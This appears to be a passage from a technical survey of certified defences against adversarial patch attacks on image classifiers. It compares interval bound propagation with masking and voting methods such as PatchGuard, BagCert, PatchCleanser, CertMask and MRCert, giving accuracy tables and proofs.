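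The attacker fully controls the inputs of such units, so their intervals are the same for every image, and even exact bounds would be wide. IBP adds further looseness, which grows with depth. Mao and colleagues also show that linear layers with fewer outputs than inputs lose precision even when each box is as small as possible. An image classifier has to reduce its input to fewer values at some point, and an ImageNet photograph has 150,528 of them.

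Training can make the interval bounds much tighter, but it lowers accuracy. It is unknown how much accuracy would be lost when training against patches on large images. The closest evidence comes from IBP-based training against small changes to every pixel.

### Results on larger images against small changes

Patch training took a lot of compute because it looped over placements. With a single box per image, De Palma trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, shrunk to 64×64, in roughly four days on one GPU. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) therefore go too far in *Position* when they call interval propagation infeasible for complex architectures or high-dimensional data, citing the patch paper among their sources.

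The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent, for changes of up to 1/255 to every pixel. A change of 1/255 is one grey level, half the smallest radius commonly used on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Figures from | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet at 64×64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Earlier work | 26.8 / 19.8 | 16.0 / 6.1 |
| IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 32.1 / 21.6 | – |
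| SABR, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 42.1 / 27.4 | – |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 39.8 / 30.7 | – |
| CC-IBP | De Palma | 41.3 / 26.5 | 26.4 / 13.6 |
| CC-IBP with distillation | De Palma | 43.9 / 27.6 | 28.6 / 14.1 |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 40.1 / 28.2 | – |

In the first row, the Tiny ImageNet figures come from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark, and the ImageNet figures come from Gowal and colleagues. All the other results date from 2026. Certified accuracy on the downscaled ImageNet has more than doubled since 2018, but it is still only 14% for a change too small to see.

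MTL-IBP and CC-IBP combine interval bounds with an attack. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the IBP loss and the loss on an attacked image, with weight α on the IBP loss. CC-IBP averages the margins instead of the losses. De Palma used α = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but values between 0.002 and 0.005 on the two larger datasets. So the best results on larger images come from training that gives interval bounds very little weight.

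The resulting networks are hard to certify with fast bounds. Kaulen and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network trained with MTL-IBP at 2/255 whose certified accuracy is 51.4% with fast bounds. The published result is 63.2% with a full search, which divides the problem into cases and can take many minutes per image. On the shrunken ImageNet, De Palma's verification took roughly 12 days. Repeating it naively for each of the 3,025 placements of a 10×10 patch would take about a century. Stopping at the first failed placement would save much of that time, but every certified image would still need all 3,025 proofs.

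### Scores at one setting and trade-off curves

A single published score depends partly on how a method's developers balanced clean and certified accuracy. For MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet, the original paper reported 37.6% clean and 26.1% certified accuracy, while CTBench reported lower clean accuracy (36.0%) but higher certified accuracy (27.7%).

Kaulen and colleagues therefore looked for each method's whole trade-off curve, the settings where neither clean nor certified accuracy can rise without the other falling. For each method and dataset, they ran three automated searches of 100 settings. They guided the search with bounds that take little compute, then checked the best settings with an exact verifier limited to 1,000 seconds. One of the MTL-IBP networks they found reached 39.8% clean and 30.7% certified accuracy, better than both earlier results on both measures.

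Poor tuning had also distorted comparisons between methods. In CTBench, SABR's certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was 1.1 points above plain IBP's. After retuning, one SABR setting reached 28.9%, over seven points above the best IBP setting listed. SABR did better where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP did better where certified accuracy was high.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, however, the newer methods had almost no advantage in certified accuracy. Retuned IBP reached 35.4% certified and 51.0% clean accuracy, while retuned MTL-IBP reached 35.3% and 54.2%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

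All these figures are somewhat too high because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 searches at 2/255 with separate validation images, every method's curve was worse.

### What robust teachers added

Distillation trains a certified network, the student, using a network trained against attacks as its teacher. The teacher is usually more accurate but hard to certify. De Palma trains the student to classify correctly and to reproduce the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. If IBP bounds a student value between l and u and the teacher's value is t, the squared difference is at most the larger of (l − t)² and (u − t)². The training penalty uses this bound, with each end of the interval moved towards the student's value on an attacked image. When α is small, the ends move most of the way.

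Distillation raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points and certified accuracy by 1.2 points on Tiny ImageNet, averaged over six runs. On the shrunken ImageNet, the gains were 2.2 and 0.6 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one point and certified accuracy hardly changed. The students were still much less accurate than their teachers on clean images. On the shrunken ImageNet, one student classified 28.2% of them correctly and its teacher 40.3%, although the verifier could not certify any of the first 500 images for the teacher.

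Melis and colleagues instead distil the teacher's class probabilities. Their method, AD-CERT, trains the student to give an attacked image the probabilities the teacher gives the clean one, and adds the ordinary IBP loss. In their comparison on Tiny ImageNet, AD-CERT certified 27.7% of images and De Palma's method certified 23.6%. But De Palma reported 27.9% for the same method with a different teacher, so the teacher may account for much of the difference.

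Melis and colleagues describe their 28.2% certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet as the state of the art. The retuned MTL-IBP network, trained without a teacher, certified 2.5 points more at almost the same clean accuracy. Distillation has a clearer advantage at high clean accuracy, where De Palma's networks had slightly better clean and certified accuracy than the most accurate SABR setting that Kaulen and colleagues list.

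### Why these results are not evidence of patch robustness

A certificate for changes of 1/255 to every pixel doesn't cover a patch that turns a black pixel white. If the margin is x₁ − 0.5 and x₁ is 0.9, changing every pixel by 1/255 leaves the margin near 0.4, but a one-pixel patch can lower it to −0.5 by setting x₁ to 0.

A network can also withstand patches but fail against small changes to every pixel. Suppose a 64×64 greyscale image has an average pixel value of 0.5, and the network's margin is the average minus 0.497. Darkening every pixel by 1/255 lowers the margin from 0.003 to about −0.001, which changes the prediction. A 2×2 patch can lower the margin by at most 4/4,096, or about 0.001, so the patch can't change the prediction.

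The results for small changes can still give a rough idea of how hard the patch problem is. On CIFAR-10, IBP reaches similar accuracies against small changes and patches. The table's figures are percentages, and those for small changes are 2021 results listed by Kaulen and colleagues.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 patch | 65.8 | 51.9 |
| 2/255 to every pixel | 66.8 | 52.9 |
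| 5×5 patch | 47.8 | 30.3 |
| 8/255 to every pixel | 48.9 | 35.0 |

The networks and training differ, so the match may be partly a coincidence. If it holds, newer training methods could help considerably with 2×2 patches but very little with 5×5 ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a 10×10 patch would then be far harder to certify against than changes of 1/255, for which the best certified accuracy is about 31%.

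### Practical limits or limits of interval analysis

There are good reasons to think the limits are practical. Random-patch training would make even ImageNet feasible, and a larger network raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than training on every placement did. The patch networks date from 2020, and nobody appears to have retrained them with mixed losses, robust teachers or automated tuning. Kaulen and colleagues found that IBP gives better trade-offs with more weight on the ordinary loss, a term that patch training dropped. Shorter time limits could also reduce the computation exact verifiers need. On CIFAR-10, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the trade-off curves unchanged.

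The case against interval analysis is based on how it performs when the input intervals are wide. At a perturbation radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, years of new methods have barely improved on IBP's certified accuracy. The gains on larger images came at 1/255, from networks that need a slow verifier, and patches multiply its running time by the number of placements. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255, where a specialised design called SortNet certifies 40.4% of images. SortNet's guarantee would not help with patches, because it depends only on the largest change to any pixel. A patch can change a pixel by the full range, so the guarantee would have to cover every possible image.

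Limited compute explains why nobody has trained on every patch placement in ImageNet, but not why results are lacking on Tiny ImageNet, where random-patch training would take about three days on one old graphics card. Loose bounds are a more likely reason, although researchers may also have lost interest once other methods could certify robustness to patches on full-size photographs. The Tiny ImageNet experiment would help settle the question if it measured both certified accuracy and accuracy under a strong patch attack. High accuracy under attack but low certified accuracy would suggest that the interval bounds used in the final check are too loose. If both were low, the more likely cause would be the restrictions that interval training places on the weights.

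## How certified patch accuracy is reached on ImageNet

The methods that certify predictions on ImageNet photographs build the classifier so that a patch can affect only a small, known part of the evidence, and then assume the worst about that part. Unlike IBP, they do not compute how far a patch could change each unit's value inside the network. Their constraint set is the same as IBP's, so certified accuracy means the same thing for equal patch sizes.

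### Local scores with small receptive fields

In an ordinary classifier, a small patch can affect the scores computed at almost every position in the image. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) studied ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network that in effect computes class scores at many positions and averages them. Each local score has a receptive field of 483×483 pixels, which is larger than the image. They attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs with patches covering 3% of the pixels. The share of positions with a wrong local prediction rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the overall prediction was wrong for 99.9% of the photographs. The patches also produced a few very large local scores, which dominated the average.

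PatchGuard therefore uses BagNet, a version of ResNet-50 in which many 3×3 convolutions become 1×1. This shrinks the receptive field to 17×17 pixels. Suppose the patch is p pixels wide, the receptive field is r pixels wide, and neighbouring receptive fields start s pixels apart. The patch can then affect at most

⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

positions in each direction. All other local scores keep their exact values, whatever the network's weights are.

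The defence also has to stop a few huge scores from determining the result. For each class, PatchGuard sets negative local scores to zero, finds the window with the highest total for that class, and deletes it. The window is as large as the area a patch can affect.

After this deletion, a wrong class's score is at most its total outside the window W that the patch affects, however large the attacker makes the scores. Let t be the class's total outside W, and e its total inside W after the attack. The deleted window has the highest total for that class, e′, so e′ is at least e. The class is left with t + e − e′, which is at most t.

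In the worst case, the true class loses all its evidence in W, and the defence then deletes the true class's highest-scoring remaining window. The image is certified if the true class's remaining evidence exceeds t for every wrong class and every window. For example, take ten positions in a row and windows of two positions. If the true class scores 2 at every position and a wrong class scores 1, the true class keeps at least 20 − 4 − 4 = 12, and the wrong class has at most t = 10 − 2 = 8.

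For patches covering 2% of an ImageNet photograph, PatchGuard reached 26.0% certified and 54.6% clean accuracy.

### Interval arithmetic at the output

BagCert, the method introduced in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, limits each local score instead of deleting the suspicious ones. A step function turns every score into 0 or 1, so each position either votes for a class or does not. A position may vote for several classes or for none. Each class's final score is its number of votes.

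For a given wrong class, let Δᵢ be the true class's vote at position i minus the wrong class's vote there. It can be −1, 0 or 1, and the margin is the sum of all the Δᵢ. Let R(l) be the set of positions whose receptive fields overlap a patch at placement l. Outside R(l), the votes cannot change. Inside it, the worst the patch can do is remove the true class's vote and add one for the wrong class, which makes Δᵢ equal to −1. The margin under attack is therefore at least

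(sum of Δᵢ over all i outside R(l)) − |R(l)|,

where |R(l)| is the number of positions in R(l). If this is positive for every wrong class and every placement, no patch can change the prediction.

IBP gives the same formula when it starts at the votes instead of the pixels. Every vote in R(l) gets the interval [0, 1], and every other vote gets an interval of zero width. The margin is a linear function of the votes, with weight 1 for the true class and −1 for the wrong class. The IBP rule for linear layers therefore takes the lower end of the true class's interval and the upper end of the wrong class's, so each affected position contributes 0 − 1 = −1.

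Ordinary IBP computes intervals from the pixels, and they loosen with every layer. BagCert instead assumes the widest interval a vote can have, so the depth of the network does not affect their width and one ordinary forward pass is enough. A footnote in the paper suggests that IBP could tighten these intervals. There is some room for this on CIFAR-10, because a 7×7 receptive field never fits inside a 5×5 patch, so every affected vote still depends partly on pixels that the attacker cannot change.

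A simpler condition requires the whole margin to exceed 2|R(l)|, since a patch can lower each affected Δᵢ by at most 2. This is more pessimistic because it treats the true class as ahead at every affected position. For example, suppose the true class is ahead at the first, fourth, seventh, tenth and thirteenth of 13 positions in a row and tied at the others, and a patch affects three adjacent positions. The margin is 5, which is less than 6, so the simpler condition fails. But the true class is ahead at exactly one of any three adjacent positions, so the sum of Δᵢ over the unaffected positions is always 4. This exceeds 3, so the sharper condition certifies the image. On ImageNet, the sharper condition raised BagCert's certified accuracy from 18.9% to 22.9% without changing the network.

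BagCert also derives its training loss from this condition. It maximises the smallest margin over the wrong classes, up to a limit set by the largest patch of interest. The step function has no useful gradient, so training replaces its gradient with that of a smooth curve.

On CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, BagCert reached 60% certified and 86% clean accuracy, compared with 30.3% and 47.8% for the best IBP network. It certified all 10,000 test images in 43 seconds on one GPU, whereas IBP needs 784 passes for each image. The same network also gave useful guarantees for patches up to 10×10.

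### Voting on strips of the image

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, limit a patch's influence without changing the network's architecture. They blank out all but one vertical strip of the image and have a base classifier vote for a class based on that strip. They repeat this for every strip position, wrapping around at the edge, and predict the class with the most votes.

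An image w pixels wide has only w strips, so the method counts the vote from every strip. Unlike randomized ablation, it needs no sampling, so its guarantee is deterministic.

A patch m pixels wide overlaps m + s − 1 strips of width s. On each of these strips, the attacker can at most take one vote from the true class and give one to a wrong class, which reduces the true class's lead by two. The prediction is therefore safe if the lead over every other class is greater than

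2(m + s − 1).

With 5×5 patches and four-pixel strips on CIFAR-10, a patch overlaps eight of the 32 strips, so a lead of 17 votes is enough. Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks instead of strips. A patch then overlaps (m + s − 1)² blocks, which changes the required lead. This condition on the vote lead is the simpler of the two described for BagCert.

Strips work well against square patches but badly against wide, flat ones. With four-pixel strips on CIFAR-10, a patch 12 pixels wide and two high overlaps 15 strips, so the winning class must lead by more than 30 of the 32 votes. For a patch 24 pixels wide and one high, the lead would have to exceed 54 votes, which is impossible. In the tests in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, certified accuracy with strips fell close to zero for both shapes, while BagCert's stayed at 40% or more for every patch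 shape with an area of 24 pixels.

For 5×5 patches, the strip method reached 57.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the easiest dataset, it reached 52.4%, below IBP's average of 60.4%. Levine and Feizi also reported the first certified patch accuracy on ImageNet, 13.9% with a clean accuracy of 44.6%, for 42×42 patches on images 299 pixels wide. The 13.9% is a guaranteed minimum, and it is about equal to the accuracy that the broken defence LGS had kept under attack.

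Later versions replaced the base classifier with a vision transformer (ViT), a network that divides the image into small squares and processes each one using information from all the others. *MRCert* lists 41.4% certified and 70.8% clean accuracy for ViP, a 2022 version, against 32×32 patches on 224×224 images.

### Covering the patch with masks

PatchCleanser, the defence by Xiang and colleagues, hides a small part of a photograph and shows the classifier the rest, unlike a strip, which shows only a small part.

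The defence first needs a set of masks such that every possible patch lies entirely under at least one of them. If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide for every patch of width p to fit under one. For a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image, 36 masks of 64×64 pixels, arranged in a 6×6 grid, cover all 37,249 possible placements.

To classify an image, PatchCleanser applies each mask in turn and compares the predictions.

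1. If all the predictions agree, it returns that class.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose prediction differs from the most common one and adds every possible second mask. If the prediction never changes, it returns that class.
3. If no mask passes this test, it returns the most common class from the first round.

The certificate requires the classifier to be correct on the unmodified image under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. With 36 masks, this means 666 different masked images.

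If an attacker adds a patch to an image that meets this condition, some mask M hides the whole patch, so the attacked and clean images are identical under M. The classifier gives the true class for this masked image, and still does after the defence adds any second mask.

This rules out an error at each step. If all first-round predictions agree, they match the prediction under M, which is the true class. A mask with a wrong prediction cannot pass the second round, because adding M changes the prediction to the true class. Finally, if the most common class is wrong, the prediction under M differs from it. M then passes the second round, and PatchCleanser returns the true class before reaching the third step.

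The proof works for any classifier because it relies only on the predictions for masked clean images. It needs no bounds on the network's behavior on patched images and no assumptions about receptive fields or weights. The certification procedure checks a short list of masked clean images instead of a large set of attacked ones.

Two 64×64 masks hide at most 16% of the image, and good classifiers are often still correct with that much hidden. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reached 62.1% certified accuracy for 2% patches with a ViT and 53.0% with a ResNet. With the ViT, its clean accuracy was 83.9%, less than a percentage point below that of the undefended network. Some images fail the check even though no 32×32 patch could affect them, because the masks are larger than the patch and the condition requires two of them.

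### Training on masked images

PatchCleanser depends on how well the classifier recognises partly hidden objects rather than on tight bounds, and training can improve this recognition. Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers with Cutout, which blanks out randomly placed squares in the training images.

*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used harder training examples than random Cutout produces. Its method, Greedy Cutout, finds the single mask that gives the highest loss, keeps it, and then finds the second mask that gives the highest loss in combination with the first. With 36 masks, this takes 71 forward passes per image instead of the 666 needed to check every pair. The search may miss the worst pair, but the network trains on the kind of image that causes certificates to fail.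 For a ViT on ImageNet, certified accuracy against patches covering 3% of the image rose from 58.1% with random Cutout to 62.3% with Greedy Cutout.

The effect of masking can be far larger on images whose classes differ only in a small detail. In November 2026, *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs. In a small convolutional network with normal training, a mask near the edge caused about 3% errors, while each of the four central masks caused 50% to 59% because 30, 50 and 80 signs look alike once the digits are hidden. The defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

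Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images partly covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's masks. Half the time, they drew the first mask from the central part of the grid. They did not change the defence or the certification procedure. The table gives percentages for patches covering 2.4% of the image.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy with the defence | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
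| Small convolutional | Normal | 93.8 | 1.7 |
| Small convolutional | Masked images | 93.2 | 53.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Normal | 96.1 | 4.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Masked images | 93.7 | 60.0 |

These gains overstate the advantage over PatchCleanser as published, which fine-tunes its networks with Cutout, because the normally trained networks here had no training on masked images. The study also used only 2,000 of the 12,630 test images and one training run per setting. Even so, differences of more than 50 points leave little doubt that a masking defence needs a classifier trained for masking, much as interval certificates need a network trained for tight intervals.

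### Correct labels and mere alarms

Under a weaker guarantee, the system only has to detect an attack. Suppose the classifier labels a clean image correctly under each mask applied alone. If a patch then changes the prediction, the mask that hides the patch restores the true class, and the system can raise an alarm because the two predictions disagree. This requires correct predictions with one mask at a time instead of two, so more images qualify. Xiang and colleagues tested Minority Reports, a defence of this kind, with a ViT on ImageNet and measured 74.3% certified accuracy for 2% patches.

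That figure is not directly comparable to PatchCleanser's 62.1%, because an attacker can make a detector raise an alarm on every image, and alarms are of little use in a car with no driver to take over. The detector's highest score also came at a lower clean accuracy. At a clean accuracy of about 84%, both methods certified around 60% of images.

*CertMask*, published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, aims to recover the correct label with a single round of masks. It places the masks so that at least k of them hide any possible patch. If the predictions for the masked images disagree and some class appears exactly k times, it returns that class. Otherwise it returns the most common class.

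The coverage condition is sound. A mask of width M hides a patch of width p if the patch starts between 0 and M − p pixels after the mask does. Masks whose starting positions are M − p pixels apart therefore hide every patch at least once, and closer spacing gives k-fold coverage.

Coverage alone does not guarantee a correct final answer. In the main experiments k was 6, and for a 32×32 patch the formula in *CertMask* gives 1,176 masks of 48×48 pixels. Suppose six masks hide the patch and give the true class, one other mask also gives the true class, and the patch makes the remaining 1,169 predictions the same wrong class. The true class then appears seven times instead of six, so the rule returns the most common class, which is wrong. The attacker could also make a second class appear exactly six times. The count of six is itself unreliable, because more than six masks can hide a patch where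 the coverage of neighbouring masks meets.

The paper's four theorems are about how masks cover patches and how many masks are needed. None of them rules out these failures. The coverage proved in the paper does support a guarantee of detection if the classifier is correct with any one mask applied.

This affects the headline result, a gain of up to 13.4 points over PatchCleanser. With a ViT and 2% patches on ImageNet, the reported certified accuracy is 75.5% for CertMask and 62.1% for PatchCleanser. The paper also reports a larger gap of 18.5 points with a ResNet and 3% patches. CertMask's 75.5% is close to the 74.3% for detection, as one would expect if single masks decide the certificate. The comparison with PatchCleanser is fair only if CertMask also guarantees the correct label, which its proofs do not establish.

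The claimed saving in computation is also doubtful. Although PatchCleanser's computation can grow with the square of its number of masks, and CertMask's grows only in proportion, PatchCleanser uses 36 masks here. That gives at most 666 different images to classify, fewer than CertMask's 1,176. The paper reports no running times.

### Images that already carry a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate requires a clean image and its true label, which a deployed system does not have. The system could instead require all two-mask predictions to match the prediction for the unmasked image. *MRCert* (October 2026) shows that this test never certifies a successfully attacked image whose clean version was certified, because the mask that hides the patch restores the true class, which differs from the prediction for the unmasked image.

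The solution, as in the earlier camera image example, is to certify every image that could result from adding another patch to the received image, because these include the unpatched original. The proof must then account for two patches at once, the one already there and a hypothetical second one.

MRCert certifies images using up to four masks. If no combination of three masks changes the prediction made on the unmasked image, it certifies the image directly. Otherwise, it looks for a first mask after which no combination of three more masks changes the prediction. If it finds one, it can then certify the label it recovered by hiding the patch. If every four-mask prediction on a clean image is correct, MRCert will certify that image and every patched version of it.

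In a test on 500 attacked ImageNet photographs, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the images on which a 16×16 patch had fooled the undefended network, and for 24.8% with 32×32 patches. The older masking certificate covered none of these images. MRCert's extra masks make certificates harder to obtain on clean images. For 32×32 patches, its certified accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 53.4% for the older method in the same tests. Only 15.6% of the images met the four-mask condition that guarantees a certificate after any attack.

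### Accuracy and cost

Most of PatchCleanser's computation goes into running the whole network dozens of times. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces this computation by combining masks with small receptive fields. The first part of its network has small receptive fields and runs only once. The defence then masks the resulting features instead of the image, so only the remaining layers have to run again for each mask. Masking at a deeper layer makes the defence faster but usually less accurate.

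The table gives ImageNet results in per cent. The speeds, in images per second, come from the PatchCURE tests, which used one RTX A4000 graphics card and unmodified images. An undefended ViT classified 191.7 images per second on the same card. All patches cover about 2% of the image, except the 16×16 ones, which cover 0.5%. Every certified accuracy refers to correct classification, though this is uncertain for CertMask.

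| Method | Year | Patch | Clean | Certified | Cost at prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CertMask*, ViT | 2026 | 32×32 | 84.5 | 75.5, correct label not proved | about 1,176 passes |
| *MRCert* | 2026 | 32×32 | 81.3 | 39.5 | about 2.4 seconds with certificate |
| PatchCURE, as tested in *MRCert* | 2026 | 32×32 | 81.4 | 53.4 | not reported |
| *MRCert* | 2026 | 16×16 | 81.3 | 57.8 | about 2.4 seconds with certificate |
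| PatchCURE, as tested in *MRCert* | 2026 | 16×16 | 81.6 | 63.5 | not reported |
| Greedy Cutout, ViT | 2023 (history) | 32×32 | 82.4 | 64.9 | same procedure as PatchCleanser |
| PatchCURE, most robust | 2023 (history) | 32×32 | 82.5 | 61.6 | 2.0 images per second |
| PatchCURE, fastest | 2023 (history) | 32×32 | 78.3 | 44.2 | 189.9 images per second |
| PatchCleanser, ViT | 2021 (history) | 32×32 | 82.5 | 61.1 | 2.1 images per second |
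| BagCert | 2021 (history) | 32×32 | 45.3 | 22.7 | 181.4 images per second |
| PatchGuard | 2020 (history) | 32×32 | 54.6 | 26.0 | 177.4 images per second |
| Voting on strips | 2020 (history) | 42×42 of 299×299 | 44.6 | 13.9 | 1.5 images per second |

The Greedy Cutout figures are as quoted in *CertMask*. The PatchCleanser row is for a network trained only on ImageNet, while the 62.1% reported earlier came from a network also trained on a larger collection of photographs. MRCert's time is the average per image, based on the 34 hours it took to certify the 50,000 validation images on a different graphics card.

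Excluding CertMask, the highest certified accuracy in the table for a 2% patch dates from 2023 and is less than three points above PatchCleanser's original result. Speed has improved much more. The fastest version of PatchCURE runs about 90 times as fast as PatchCleanser, at almost the speed of an undefended ViT, and still certifies far more images than BagCert or PatchGuard.

The fast methods get their speed by restricting the architecture, which lowers accuracy. Xiang and colleagues measured 67.3% accuracy for an undefended BagNet with 17×17 receptive fields, against 80.1% for an undefended ResNet-50. Limiting a ViT's receptive fields to 32×32 pixels lowered its accuracy from 83.7% to 72.7%. This loss is smaller than in the 2020 results, so part of PatchGuard's low clean accuracy came from its training rather than its small receptive fields.

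### The assumed patch size and shape

A masking defence needs a set of masks fixed before the image is received. If the real patch is larger than expected, there may be no mask that covers it completely, and the guarantee no longer holds. BagCert and the voting method use the assumed patch size only in the certification condition, so the same classifier can provide guarantees for several sizes. Larger patches affect more votes, however, so fewer images can be certified.

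Masks that are too large are safer than masks that are too small. When Xiang and colleagues configured PatchCleanser for patches with four times the real area, its clean accuracy hardly changed. Its certified accuracy fell but stayed above that of all the earlier methods in their comparison. But certified accuracy falls as patches get larger, from 46.1% for 64×64 patches, which cover 8% of the image, to 20.5% for 112×112 patches, which cover a quarter of it.

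Certified accuracy also falls when the patch's shape is unknown. To protect against every rectangle covering up to 1% of the image, PatchCleanser needs masks for six basic shapes, from a flat band across the full width to a narrow one from top to bottom. On 500 ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy was 49.8% for these rectangles, compared with 68.2% for squares alone.
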